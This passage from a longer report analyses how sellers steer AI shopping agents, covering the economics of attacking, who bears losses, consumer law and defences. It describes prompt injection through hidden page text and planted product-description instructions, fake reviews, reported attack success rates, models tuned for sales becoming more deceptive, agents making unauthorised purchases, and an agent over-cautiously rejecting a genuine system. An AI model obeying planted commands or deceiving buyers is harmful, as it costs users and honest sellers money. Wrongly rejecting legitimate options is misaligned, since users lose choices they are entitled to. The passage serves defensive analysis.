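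Honest sellers can lose business when an agent becomes suspicious, as well as when a rival's text influences it. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine system for running AI agents, in eight of ten tests that contained no attack.

### What later tests add

The models that Nestaas and colleagues attacked are long out of date, and newer ones resist hidden instructions much better. When Chen and colleagues inserted false evidence into the search results of 13 models, hidden instructions got the attacker's product recommended in only 0.3% of cases on average. Using three pages that seemed to agree independently worked in 24.8% of cases, and using a chain of pages that cited one another worked in 37.2%. Across all types of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while Gemini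 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases.

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* also found that false claims usually worked better than instructions. By editing one saved web page, its attacking model moved a real hotel, restaurant or tour operator to first place in 62 of 124 trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the businesses reached first place in 160 runs without an attack. Each trial allowed up to 20 attempts, and about a quarter of the trials used techniques picked because they had already worked. The saved pages also went straight to the model, so the result doesn't show that the edits would still work in a live search.

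Both of these tests had a single attacker. The evidence on competition since 2024 comes mainly from ordinary rewriting of product descriptions. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to recommend products from lists of ten, and increased the number of sellers with improved descriptions from one to ten. The best method, a summary written for the model, raised retail products by 0.36 of a place on average in the main test. The gain shrank towards zero as more sellers used the method, partly because one product can rise only if another falls.

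A seller who leaves its document unedited loses share of the agent's answer when rivals rewrite theirs. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model five documents and measured how much of its answer drew on each, giving more weight to earlier sentences. An unedited document's share was about 20% when nobody edited, and it averaged 18% across tests in which rivals had rewritten between none and 80% of the documents. Rewriting still helped, but when 80% of the documents had been rewritten, those improved with a single standard technique had shares below the original 20%.

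The researchers trained a model to choose rewrites based on what rivals had done. Its documents held up better against rivals but strayed further from the originals, and their faithfulness score fell from 8.29 to 4.90. That score doesn't separate useful additions from invented claims. El and Zou (2025) measured deception more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. When they tuned language models to win simulated sales, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A seller who lets a model write whatever sells could therefore start misleading agents without deciding to.

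### When restraint can last

Sellers compete in the same market every month, so each can threaten to retaliate. Let *D* be a seller's monthly profit from attacking alone, *C* its profit when both hold back, and *P* its profit when both attack. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives next month's profit relative to this month's. Suppose each seller holds back until the other attacks, then attacks every month after that.

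Holding back earns *C* every month, which is worth

*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − δ).

Attacking earns *D* once and *P* from then on, which is worth

*D* + δ*P* / (1 − δ).

Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*P*, and therefore

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*).

The numerator is what a seller gains in the month it attacks. With *D* = 0.7, *C* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.35, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57. A seller who values next month's dollar at 57 cents or more does better by not attacking.

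The result depends heavily on how much mutual attack hurts the sellers. If the agent always buys from one of the two sellers and each spends 0.02 on its attack, *P* is 0.48 and the threshold rises to 0.2 / 0.22, or 0.91. Retaliation then does so little harm that it would deter only very patient sellers.

### How a partial defence can backfire

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, a paper since revised, put more detail into these three profits. Two identical sellers split a market worth 1 each month. An attack costs *k* and succeeds with probability *a*, and a lone successful attacker takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the answers become so poor that the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value. The profits are then

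*C* = 1/2

*D* = 1/2 + *a*/2 − *k*

*P* = 1/2 − (1 − β)*a*²/2 − *k*.

The *a*² in the last line is the probability that both attacks succeed. When both sellers attack and only one succeeds, each is equally likely to be the winner, so those cases average out. Putting the three profits into the earlier condition gives

δ ≥ (*a* − 2*k*) / (*a* + (1 − β)*a*²).

An example with invented figures shows why a fall in *a* may not discourage attacks. Suppose the market earns $10,000 a month, an attack costs $100 a month, β is 0.4 and δ is 0.7.

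| Attack success rate | Extra profit in the first month | Later losses, valued today | Net result of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4,400 | $5,900 | −$1,500 |
| 40% | $1,900 | $1,350 | +$550 |
| 5% | $150 | $250 | −$100 |

At a 90% success rate, sellers hold back because they fear that both attacks would succeed in 81% of later months and ruin the market. If the operator improves its agent and the success rate falls to 40%, the first month's gain drops by a little more than half. But the probability that both attacks succeed drops from 81% to 16%, so the later losses shrink by more than three-quarters. Because the defence reduces the later losses more than the first month's gain, attacking becomes worthwhile.

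A much stronger defence makes sellers hold back again, because at a 5% success rate the gain is too small to justify the cost of the attack. In this example, attacking is profitable at success rates between about 7% and 64%. The lower limit exists only because attacks cost something. If they were free, even a very unreliable attack would be worth trying, and editing its own listing costs a seller almost nothing.

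Hu also considers sellers who can choose how strong an attack to use. In the example, the most profitable attack succeeds about 36% of the time. Lowering the highest achievable success rate from 90% to 40% would therefore not help the operator, because sellers would choose 36% anyway. Hu calls this a futile defence region. The argument assumes that the rival retaliates with an equally weak attack. If the rival used the strongest attack available, a mild first attack would be much riskier, and sellers could still refrain from attacking.

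The measured success rates fall on both sides of the example's lower limit. The 31.4% rate for Gemini 3 Flash is in the range where attacking is profitable, and the 0.8% that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 mini is well below it. The comparison is rough because persuading an agent to recommend a product is worth less than capturing a whole market.

### Testing the assumptions

Real sellers are rarely identical. Hu shows that their restraint lasts only if even the most tempted seller holds back from manipulating the agent. A seller may be more tempted than its rivals because its attacks work better, cost less or matter more to it this month than later.

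Restraint is even harder to sustain with more sellers. If ten sellers share the $10,000 market equally, each earns $1,000. At a 40% success rate, a lone attacker expects $4,500. If all ten attack, the chance that every attack succeeds is about one in 10,000, so the market is hardly harmed and each seller earns about $900. The threshold for δ is then 3,500 / 3,600, or 97%. Even if mutual attack reduced everyone's profits to zero, the threshold would still be 78%.

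Hu's own analysis of many sellers is more hopeful, finding that restraint becomes easier to sustain once there are many attackers. But this result is unreliable because the formulas assign each attacker a winner's share even in cases where that attacker fails, and they don't reproduce the paper's original model when there are two sellers.

The model also assumes that each seller sees what the other did. Hu acknowledges that real sellers mostly see rankings and traffic, and treats full visibility as the best case for restraint. If a rival takes *m* months to notice an attack, the condition becomes

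δ*ᵐ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*).

With the earlier threshold of 0.57 and a delay of three months, δ must be at least 0.83. Sellers can also retaliate by mistake. Allouah and colleagues saw some products' selection rates move by about 25 percentage points after a model update, and a seller whose rate fell that much might well blame a competitor.

Permanent retaliation is an extreme response to such a mistake, but forgiveness weakens the threat. If the rival retaliates for only one month, Hu's condition is δ ≥ 1 − 2*k*/*a*. In the example with a 40% success rate, the minimum δ is then 0.95, up from 0.77 under permanent retaliation.

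Finally, the model assumes that mutual attack damages the market. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated six sellers who learned by trial and error how aggressively to word their listings. When the platform ranked products by quality, buyers ended up 9.6% better off than with no manipulation. The better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more manipulation, so manipulation tended to promote good products. Buyers were 37.1% worse off when the platform also learned to maximise its own income, including by giving weight to what sellers paid.

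Evidence from fake reviews suggests the opposite, because sellers whose products are cheap to make recover the cost fastest. Affonso's shopping agent was also a formula rather than a language model. The simulation is stronger evidence that the platform's ranking rule matters than that manipulation by competing sellers is harmless.

### A shop with no future

A throwaway shop plans to trade for a month and then disappear, so its δ is zero. The threat of retaliation can't deter it, so it attacks whenever *D* is greater than *C*, which in Hu's model means whenever *a*/2 exceeds *k*. With a 40% success rate and the $10,000 market shared by two sellers, it gains $1,900 and leaves before the losses begin. It makes the same calculation as a single attacker, weighing extra sales against the costs and expected penalty.

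Many shops fall between these extremes. If a shop values next month's dollar at 99 cents but has only an even chance of still being open, its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.50. That is below the 0.57 needed to deter an attack in the first example, so the shop attacks even though its owner is patient.

The throwaway shop also changes what established sellers do. In the payoff table, a seller facing an attacker earns 0.30 by holding back and 0.35 by attacking. If one short-lived shop replaces another every month, the established seller always faces an attacker and has no truce to protect. Its rivals' possible reactions then give it no reason to hold back, though it may still do so for fear of losing its account.

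Hu finds that a one-off cost deters impatient sellers more than patient ones, who can spread it over years of attacks. A throwaway shop that had to spend another $1,900 each time it reopened would gain nothing from the attack in the example.

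## Who bears the loss

A seller that steers shopping agents to divert 1,000 coffee machine sales earns $10,000 at the $10 margin used earlier, before the costs of the attack. Honest sellers lose $10,000 because they would have made those sales. If each buyer also ends up $8 worse off, because the machine costs more or works worse than the one the agent would otherwise have bought, buyers lose $8,000 in total.

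The honest sellers' loss is a transfer, since the attacker gains what they lose. Whether the buyers' loss is also a transfer depends on why they are worse off. If the attacker's machine has the same price and margin as its rival but is worth $8 less to the buyer, nobody receives that $8. If the two machines are identical and the attacker charges $8 more, the platform takes 15% of the extra $8 as commission and the attacker keeps the rest.

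| | Worse machine, same price | Same machine, $8 dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Honest sellers | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Attacker, before costs | +$10,000 | +$16,800 |
| Platform | $0 | +$1,200 |
| **Net loss** | **$8,000** | **$0** |

In the second case, buyers and honest sellers still lose $18,000 between them. The money spent on the attack is a net loss in both cases if it pays for work of no other value, such as writing fake reviews.

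Returns shift the loss without reducing it. Suppose one in five buyers of the worse machine returns it and buys the better one, and each return costs the attacker $8 in postage and repacking. The buyers' loss falls to $6,400, the honest sellers' loss to $8,000 and the attacker's gain to $6,400. The net loss is still $8,000, because the 200 returns cost $1,600, the same amount those buyers recovered.

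A platform may profit from steering at first. It would lose the extra $1,200 in the second case if 89 of the 1,000 buyers each placed one fewer $90 order, and refunds would cost it more. But buyers have no reason to distrust the platform or leave it unless someone discovers the steering.

If a buyer complains about an $8 loss, the bank has to decide who bears it. Half an hour of an employee's time at $40 an hour would cost the bank $20. Few buyers would spend half an hour on such a complaint, so they tend to bear small losses themselves.

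### Why a steered purchase is hard to dispute

Suppose a buyer learns that the $92 machine was a poor choice and calls the bank. Banks did not design their dispute procedures for this case, in which the buyer asked the agent to shop, approved the total and received a working machine that matches the request.

| | Unauthorised charge | Fake shop | Steered purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user agree to pay? | No | Yes | Yes |
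| What did the user receive? | Nothing | Nothing, or a counterfeit | A product that fits the request |
| What does the user have to show? | They did not authorise the payment | The goods never came or were not as described | Someone covertly influenced the agent |
| Usual remedy | Refund from the bank | Chargeback | Return, if the shop or the law allows it |
| Who is usually left with the loss? | The bank or the merchant | The shop's payment provider, if the fraudster has disappeared | The user |

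In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards. Under both, a payment is unauthorised only if someone without authority made it and the customer received no benefit from it. A buyer whose agent was steered gave the agent authority and received the product, so the payment meets neither condition.

*Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026), a white paper produced with the Consumer Bankers Association, examines possible gaps in these two laws when customers don't directly authorise a payment at the point of sale. These gaps matter most for agents that pay without asking. A Muse user who approves every total has clearly authorised the payment, even if the agent chose the product because of a fake review. Mastercard says more generally that a payment can be technically authorised when the agent's actions no longer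 reflect what the user intended.

The buyer has a better case if the listing itself was false. If it promised a steel boiler and the machine has an aluminium one, the goods are not as described. But a seller can steer an agent with invented reviews and still describe the machine accurately, so the goods match their description.

Incomplete evidence can also make it hard to decide who should bear the loss. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. It is even less likely to see the pages the agent read. On 25 November, Shopify announced that it was giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on orders placed by agents, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reported. This protects honest merchants from customers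 who falsely deny an order, but it could also help a seller who steered the agent, since that seller could use the same evidence to show that the user approved the order.

### What banks and operators promise

Banks generally treat an agent's purchase as the customer's own. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to someone the customer has given a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the payment as authorised. Wells Fargo told customers in November 2026 that they are responsible for how their agents use their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

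Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. A kettle ordered instead of a coffee machine is plainly incorrect, but it is less clear whether a $92 coffee machine counts as incorrect when the user asked for a good one under $100.

Operators' terms offer users little more protection. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024, which predate Dots, provided its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. An $8 loss falls well within that cap, but the user would have difficulty showing that OpenAI owed anything for a bad choice, especially as the terms warned users not to rely on the output alone.

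### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a report on the risks of letting AI agents shop. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes the banks as saying that "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests." Customers liked the idea of shopping agents but worried that one might buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to scammers. They also didn't know whom to turn to if something went wrong.

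This is consistent with a survey published the month before, in which half of the respondents liked AI as a way to find the best price, but only 18% trusted it to act in their best interest and 15% trusted it to sort out a failed transaction (Digital Transactions, 2026).

The banks warned that agents might ask for card details and type them straight into websites, or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. That second risk is a different kind of steering, in which the agent picks the right coffee machine but pays for it in a way that leaves the user without a chargeback if it never arrives. Criminals might also impersonate agents or merchants, and merchants could face a surge in chargebacks (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*).

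The banks proposed five principles for AI developers: transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between systems. They also wanted an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what the customer authorized and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record would quickly settle a dispute over an agent that spent $150 against a $100 limit. It would help in a steering dispute only if it included the pages and reviews the agent read before paying. Without them, the record would show a reasonable request followed by a suitable purchase.

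The banks have their own interests here, because they issue the cards that rival payment methods would replace and would have to handle the extra disputes. Their fears about scams are well founded, because assistants have already recommended fake shops, but the report is a warning about what could happen and doesn't measure losses from steering.

### Consumer law and text written for software

Legislators wrote consumer protection law with human readers in mind, but it easily covers fake reviews, whoever reads them. The FTC's rule on reviews bars American businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists posting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote a product, which makes the practice unfair in all circumstances. A regulator relying on the blacklist doesn't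 have to prove that the review would have influenced an average consumer, so a seller can't defend a fake review by saying it was meant only for AI agents.

Hidden commands are less clearly *deceptive* under US law, which defines a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If a seller hides white text on a white page telling agents to prefer one machine, no person has read anything false. The FTC could argue that the seller misled the user about why the agent recommended the machine, but the seller could reply that it told the user nothing.

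The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices, and this seems a better route. It has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. Users can't reasonably avoid harm from text they never see, and a command to favour one seller has no obvious benefit.

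Under the EU's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches or is addressed to. A hidden command reaches an agent, but a court could decide that it also reaches the consumer through the agent's recommendation. That reading would fit the directive's purpose, though the wording leaves room for argument.

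Undisclosed advertising raises a similar question. The EU blacklist includes showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. If a shop labels a result as sponsored and the agent drops the label, the shop may still have complied. The case is much simpler against an operator that takes the sponsor's money and doesn't tell the user, because the operator deals with the user directly. In both jurisdictions, omitting a fact that matters to the decision can be unlawful. State of AI notes that US companies deploying shopping agents already face claims under FTC and state deception law, even without rules written for agents.

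A truthful best-seller claim is generally lawful in both places, even if it makes an agent accept a 21% higher price. The law protects buyers from misleading statements, but a user has no legal claim against the seller if the agent misjudges an accurate one.

These laws also differ in who can use them. American consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, though many state laws let them bring their own claims. An honest seller can sue a rival for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but has to show that the rival made a false or misleading statement of fact and that the seller lost business as a result. Citing an invented clinical trial would meet the first requirement, but a command to "choose this one" probably wouldn't. EU consumers harmed by an unfair practice are entitled to remedies including compensation and a price reduction.

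EU buyers can also generally return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, whereas US buyers mostly rely on the shop's own policy. EU buyers may have to pay the return postage, though, and if that costs $8, returning the machine to recover an $8 loss gains them nothing.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the platform's interest

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows that a platform's interests can differ from its shoppers'. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. It complained that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity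 had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order about a week later and set it aside on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. Amazon's lawsuit continues in the district court.

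Amazon complained about risks to shoppers, including to their privacy, and about the effect on its advertising. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that it has to filter out AI-generated advert views before charging advertisers. An advert that only an agent sees is worth less to Amazon, and the price experiments suggest that a "Sponsored" tag can put agents off. Perplexity argued that after eight months Amazon had shown no evidence of harm, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity’s agents can still shop on Amazon’s marketplaces* (2026).

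NatWest's *Agentic payments* found that many merchants also feared losing direct contact with customers and having to compete mainly on price. Shoppers may welcome some of that competition. A platform that shuts out agents for safety may also be protecting its advertising income. But Amazon has a fair point about identification, because a platform that can't tell which visitors are agents will struggle to investigate who is steering them.

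The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon was blocking Muse by September. The ruling also doesn't settle who pays for a steered purchase. A bank might argue that if the user is the one visiting Amazon, the user is also the buyer. However, the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no rule on liability in other legal contexts, according to Retail Insight Network.

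### Who should pay?

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that merchants don't agree on who pays when an agent's purchase is disputed, and that only 41% are highly confident in the existing liability frameworks. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the *cheapest cost avoider* is a useful starting point. It places a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. For steering, that is usually the attacker, who could have prevented the loss by not attacking.

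Making the seller refund buyers and give up its $10,000 would remove the motive for the attack, provided someone catches the attack. The main objection is that the seller may be impossible to identify or may have closed its shop. Holding sellers responsible for any planted text that benefits them would make cases easier to prove, but a rival could then frame a seller by planting a crude command in its favour and reporting it. A fair rule would require evidence linking the seller to the text, such as a payment to the reviewer.

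**The operator.** The operator chooses the model, can keep a record of everything the agent read and can improve the agent for all its users at once. If it had to pay the $8,000, it would have more reason to make the agent harder to steer. But it could end up insuring every disappointing purchase. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 purchases were steered, and 1% of the other buyers also claim $8 because they regret what they bought. The operator would face 990 unfounded claims and up to 1,000 valid ones, and would have little evidence to tell them apart. It might respond by letting its agent buy only from famous brands, which would hurt small honest sellers. UK Finance (2025) adds that when several agents take part in a purchase, one agent's error can spread to the others, and it is hard to say who is at fault.

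A marketplace platform can recover a loss that a buyer can't, because it knows who its sellers are, hosts their reviews and can often withhold their money. It also keeps its commission on steered sales, which weakens any claim that it is a bystander. But it doesn't control a buying guide on another website or an email in the user's inbox, and it can't see how an agent weighed what it read. A platform that had to pay for every mistake an agent made would have a new reason to block agents.

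Leaving the loss with the user is simple, and it encourages people to give precise instructions and check what they approve. This is roughly what happens today with purchases that can't be returned. But a user who checks the order still can't see the text an attacker planted for the agent, and an operator that bears none of the loss has less reason to prevent these attacks.

A bank could refund the user first and recover the money later, as it does with a chargeback. Users then wouldn't have to find the seller. But the bank has the least control over what the agent reads, and its other customers would probably pay for whatever it failed to recover.

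A workable rule would divide losses according to what each party could have known. If the agent's record shows that it followed a hidden command, the operator should refund the user and pursue the seller or platform, because the failure can be identified and only the operator can fix the software. If a fake marketplace review led the agent to buy, the platform should bear more of the loss because it has a better chance of detecting the fraud. If the agent gave too much weight to an honest advert, the user would still bear the loss unless the operator had promised something better. Applying this rule requires keeping the pages the agent read and letting someone other than the operator examine them.

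## What makes steering harder or less profitable

In the earlier formula for an attacker's expected profit, *N* × Δ*s* × *m* − *C* − *p* × *F*, defences can lower the number of sessions (*N*), the effect on the agent's choices (Δ*s*) or the margin (*m*). They can also raise the cost of the attack (*C*), the chance of being caught (*p*) or the penalty (*F*). Because *N*, Δ*s* and *m* are multiplied together, modest reductions in each compound. Halving all three would cut the $10,000 in the earlier example to $1,250.

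### Limiting how many agents read planted text

A platform can reduce *N* by removing planted text quickly. Spread over a year, the example's 10,000 sessions are about 27 a day, each worth $1 to the attacker (a 10-percentage-point rise times a $10 margin). A fake review that stays up for 100 days, roughly as long as Amazon took to delete those in the fake-review study, brings in about $2,740. If the platform removes it after a week, it brings in about $190, less than the $200 the attack cost.

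Fast filtering hurts some honest sellers because filters also flag some of their listings. A platform could instead hold new reviews until someone has checked them, but new products would then wait longer for their first reviews. Accepting reviews only from confirmed buyers keeps out attackers who don't bother to buy the product, but not sellers who refund their reviewers, because those reviewers did buy it.

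Operators can restrict where their agents shop, which blocks throwaway shops but also honest new ones. They can also require the user's approval before an agent saves anything from a web page to memory, so a planted preference lasts only one session unless the user approves it.

### Training models to ignore planted commands

Operators reduce Δ*s* for hidden commands mainly through *adversarial training*. A program writes attacks, and the model learns to finish the user's task without obeying them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker used to train the model behind Dots in this way. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. If every failure became a sale, the attacker's income over 10,000 sessions would fall from $3,770 to $210, barely more than the cost of the attack.

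Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a browser-use test with 110 web environments and ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded (2.64%). None succeeded with *auto mode*, which scans incoming content for planted instructions and uses a second program to block dangerous actions. In 21 of the 29 successes, the software had handed the session to an older model, as it does when a cybersecurity or biology filter triggers. When Fable 5.1 handled the session itself, about 0.9% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers to a separate system card for that newer model, so these figures aren't the company's latest.

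Both companies also report results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark reuses about 1,800 attacks that people submitted in public competitions. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
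| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The comparison is rough because the two reports use slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards. A careful seller could try 15 versions of a text on its own agent and post whichever worked, so the 15-attempt figure is more relevant to steering than the single-try rate, which was 0.1% for Fable 5.1.

These results probably overstate how well shoppers are protected. Gray Swan's attackers try to steal data, destroy it, take over systems or make unauthorised payments, all of which look out of place in most tasks, whereas ordering a different coffee machine looks like normal shopping. In StakeBench, GPT-5 resisted data theft far better than product swaps.

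Fixed attacks also go out of date, and Anthropic warns that testing with them can give a false sense of security. Its testers wrote the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's coding tests, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan trained its attacking program for longer and on more varied attacks. Scanning incoming content brought that down to 18.21%. The program had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage few sellers would have. Still, a success rate near zero may not last, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

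A model that treats page text as unreliable may also ignore a seller's useful advice about which filter basket fits, or reject a genuine product. Among competing sellers, a partial defence can make attacking more attractive than it would be with no defence.

### Keeping product text away from the purchase decision

Planted text will sometimes fool a model, so another approach is to limit what can happen next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

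One case study is a product recommender that summarises customer reviews. In the simplest design, one model reads all the reviews together. This takes no effort from the user, but just one review containing malicious instructions can lead the model to recommend a different product.

A second design makes the model quote a review for every advantage and drawback it lists. The user can check the quotations but has to work out whether a complaint comes from one customer or many. The quotations support the recommendation but may not show why the model rejected the other products, so the user could miss a smear against a rival.

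The most secure design, called *map-reduce*, has a model read each review separately and fill in a fixed form, with entries such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software can then combine the forms and rank the products, so no review reaches a model that is comparing products. A command planted in a review can change only that review's form.

Suppose 40 of a coffee machine's 50 reviews call it easy to use. One planted review raises the share from 80% to 80.4%. To reach 90%, the attacker needs 50 fake reviews. These would cost $950 at the $19 each estimated earlier for a $25 product, and reviews of a coffee machine would cost more. The design therefore raises *C* and lowers Δ*s*.

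A booking assistant, another of the case studies, is closer to a shopping agent than the recommender, which doesn't buy anything. It fixes its plan before reading any outside content, and a separate model with no access to tools then rates each hotel. A shopping agent built this way could search, rate, rank and fill the basket in a set order. Text on a coupon site couldn't make it add a $100 gift card, because the plan has no such step. But a false description could still earn a product a better rating.

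Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their case for these designs on how the designs work, and don't measure attack rates. They acknowledge that users may not know which categories matter, and suggest that a model could propose some. A fixed form can also leave out useful information, such as a customer's warning that the machine is too tall for a standard kitchen cupboard. It would also hurt an honest seller whose product has an unusual advantage.

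### Limits, approvals and signatures

A spending limit caps the money per sale. Suppose a coffee machine costs a seller $53 to buy and deliver, and the platform takes 15% of the price. If the user's limit is *L* dollars, then

*m* ≤ 0.85*L* − 53.

Lowering the limit from $100 to $75 cuts the most the seller can earn from $32 to $10.75. But the lower limit also excludes a better $80 machine that the user might have preferred, and its honest seller loses the sale.

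Requiring the user's approval prevents purchases they never agreed to. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to take care with important actions and gives it a written policy on when to ask for approval. In simulated workplaces, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of tests without the policy and 4.3% with it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. These tests challenged the models with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items rather than planted commands, so they measure how well the policy prevents accidents rather than attacks.

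Consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). But they may not be able to tell which suggestions someone has steered, since few participants in the e-book experiment could. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that when an agent asks for approval often, tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions.

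Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *digital signatures*, codes that stop matching if anyone alters the signed text. The user signs three records, called *mandates*. The intent mandate records what the user wants, the cart mandate lists the items, price and delivery details, and the payment mandate authorises the payment. So a merchant can't raise the price after the user approves it, and either side can later prove what the user signed.

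The January 2026 study *Whispers of Wealth* tested whether an attacker could influence what goes into those records. The researchers built a shopping system on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate agents for shopping, the merchant, payments and credentials, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, the attacker's product never ranked first. They then ran ten trials with an instruction planted in a product description, and the product ranked first every time. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences, such as brand.

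In ten more trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. The signatures remained valid throughout.

The study was small, with one request and one older model. Its ten successes out of ten would occur about 6% of the time even if the true success rate were 75%. It counted first places in a ranking rather than completed purchases, and a user who wanted another brand could have refused to sign. The problem remains whatever the exact rate, because a valid signature doesn't show why the agent proposed a particular order, only that the user approved it.

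*Whispers of Wealth* recommends filtering retrieved content and having software outside the model check sensitive actions. That software could stop an agent from opening another customer's account, because the rule is clear, but it couldn't easily judge whether a pair of shoes should be ranked first.

### A $90 purchase under a $100 limit

Suppose the user asks for a good coffee machine for under $100. The agent picks one for $90, although another seller offers an equally good one for $70. With the costs above, the first seller earns $23.50 from the sale, compared with the $6.50 it would have earned at $70.

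| Safeguard | Would it stop the $90 purchase? |
|---|---|
| $100 spending limit | No |
| User approves the item and total | Probably not, since both look reasonable |
| Signed mandates | No, because the user approved this order |
| Training against planted commands | Only if a command caused the choice |
| Reading each review separately | Only if the choice depended on a command or a few reviews |
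| Checking claims against platform data | Only if a false claim caused the choice and the data contradict it |
| Searching other sellers before approval | Yes, if the search finds the $70 machine and recognises it as equal |
| Rerunning the task without the suspect text | It could reveal the steering, usually after the purchase |

The limit, the approval and the signatures all check the order against what the user asked for or agreed to. The $90 machine passes because the user never asked for the cheapest of equally good machines, and the approval screen doesn't show the $70 one.

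A wider search is especially useful here. The $90 machine costs 28.6% more than the $70 one, while the strongest claim in the price audit offset a price difference of only 21.6% when GPT-4o compared coffee machines. If GPT-4o compared these two machines, with everything else equal, that claim alone probably wouldn't make it choose the $90 one. The attacker would have to keep the $70 machine out of the comparison or make it look worse.

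Ordinary software could look up the chosen model number at other shops and show the user any lower price before asking them to approve the purchase. This works well for identical products. If the products are only similar, a language model has to decide whether they are equally good, and sellers' text can influence that decision too. The search also takes time, and an honest seller with better service could lose sales to a cheaper rival.

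### When there is no command to block

Even a perfect defence against planted commands would not stop false claims and invented reviews. The models that Chen and colleagues tested ignored nearly all hidden instructions but often accepted claims on pages that cited one another. Those in Manic's shopping test often made purchases based on an obviously fake deal. The user may then approve the purchase because nothing looks wrong. Better defences against commands could therefore lead attackers to switch to persuasion without reducing steering much.

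One reply is that agents should compare sources. Suppose each of three independent buying guides has a 10% chance of containing manipulated advice. An agent that follows the majority goes wrong only if at least two are manipulated, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

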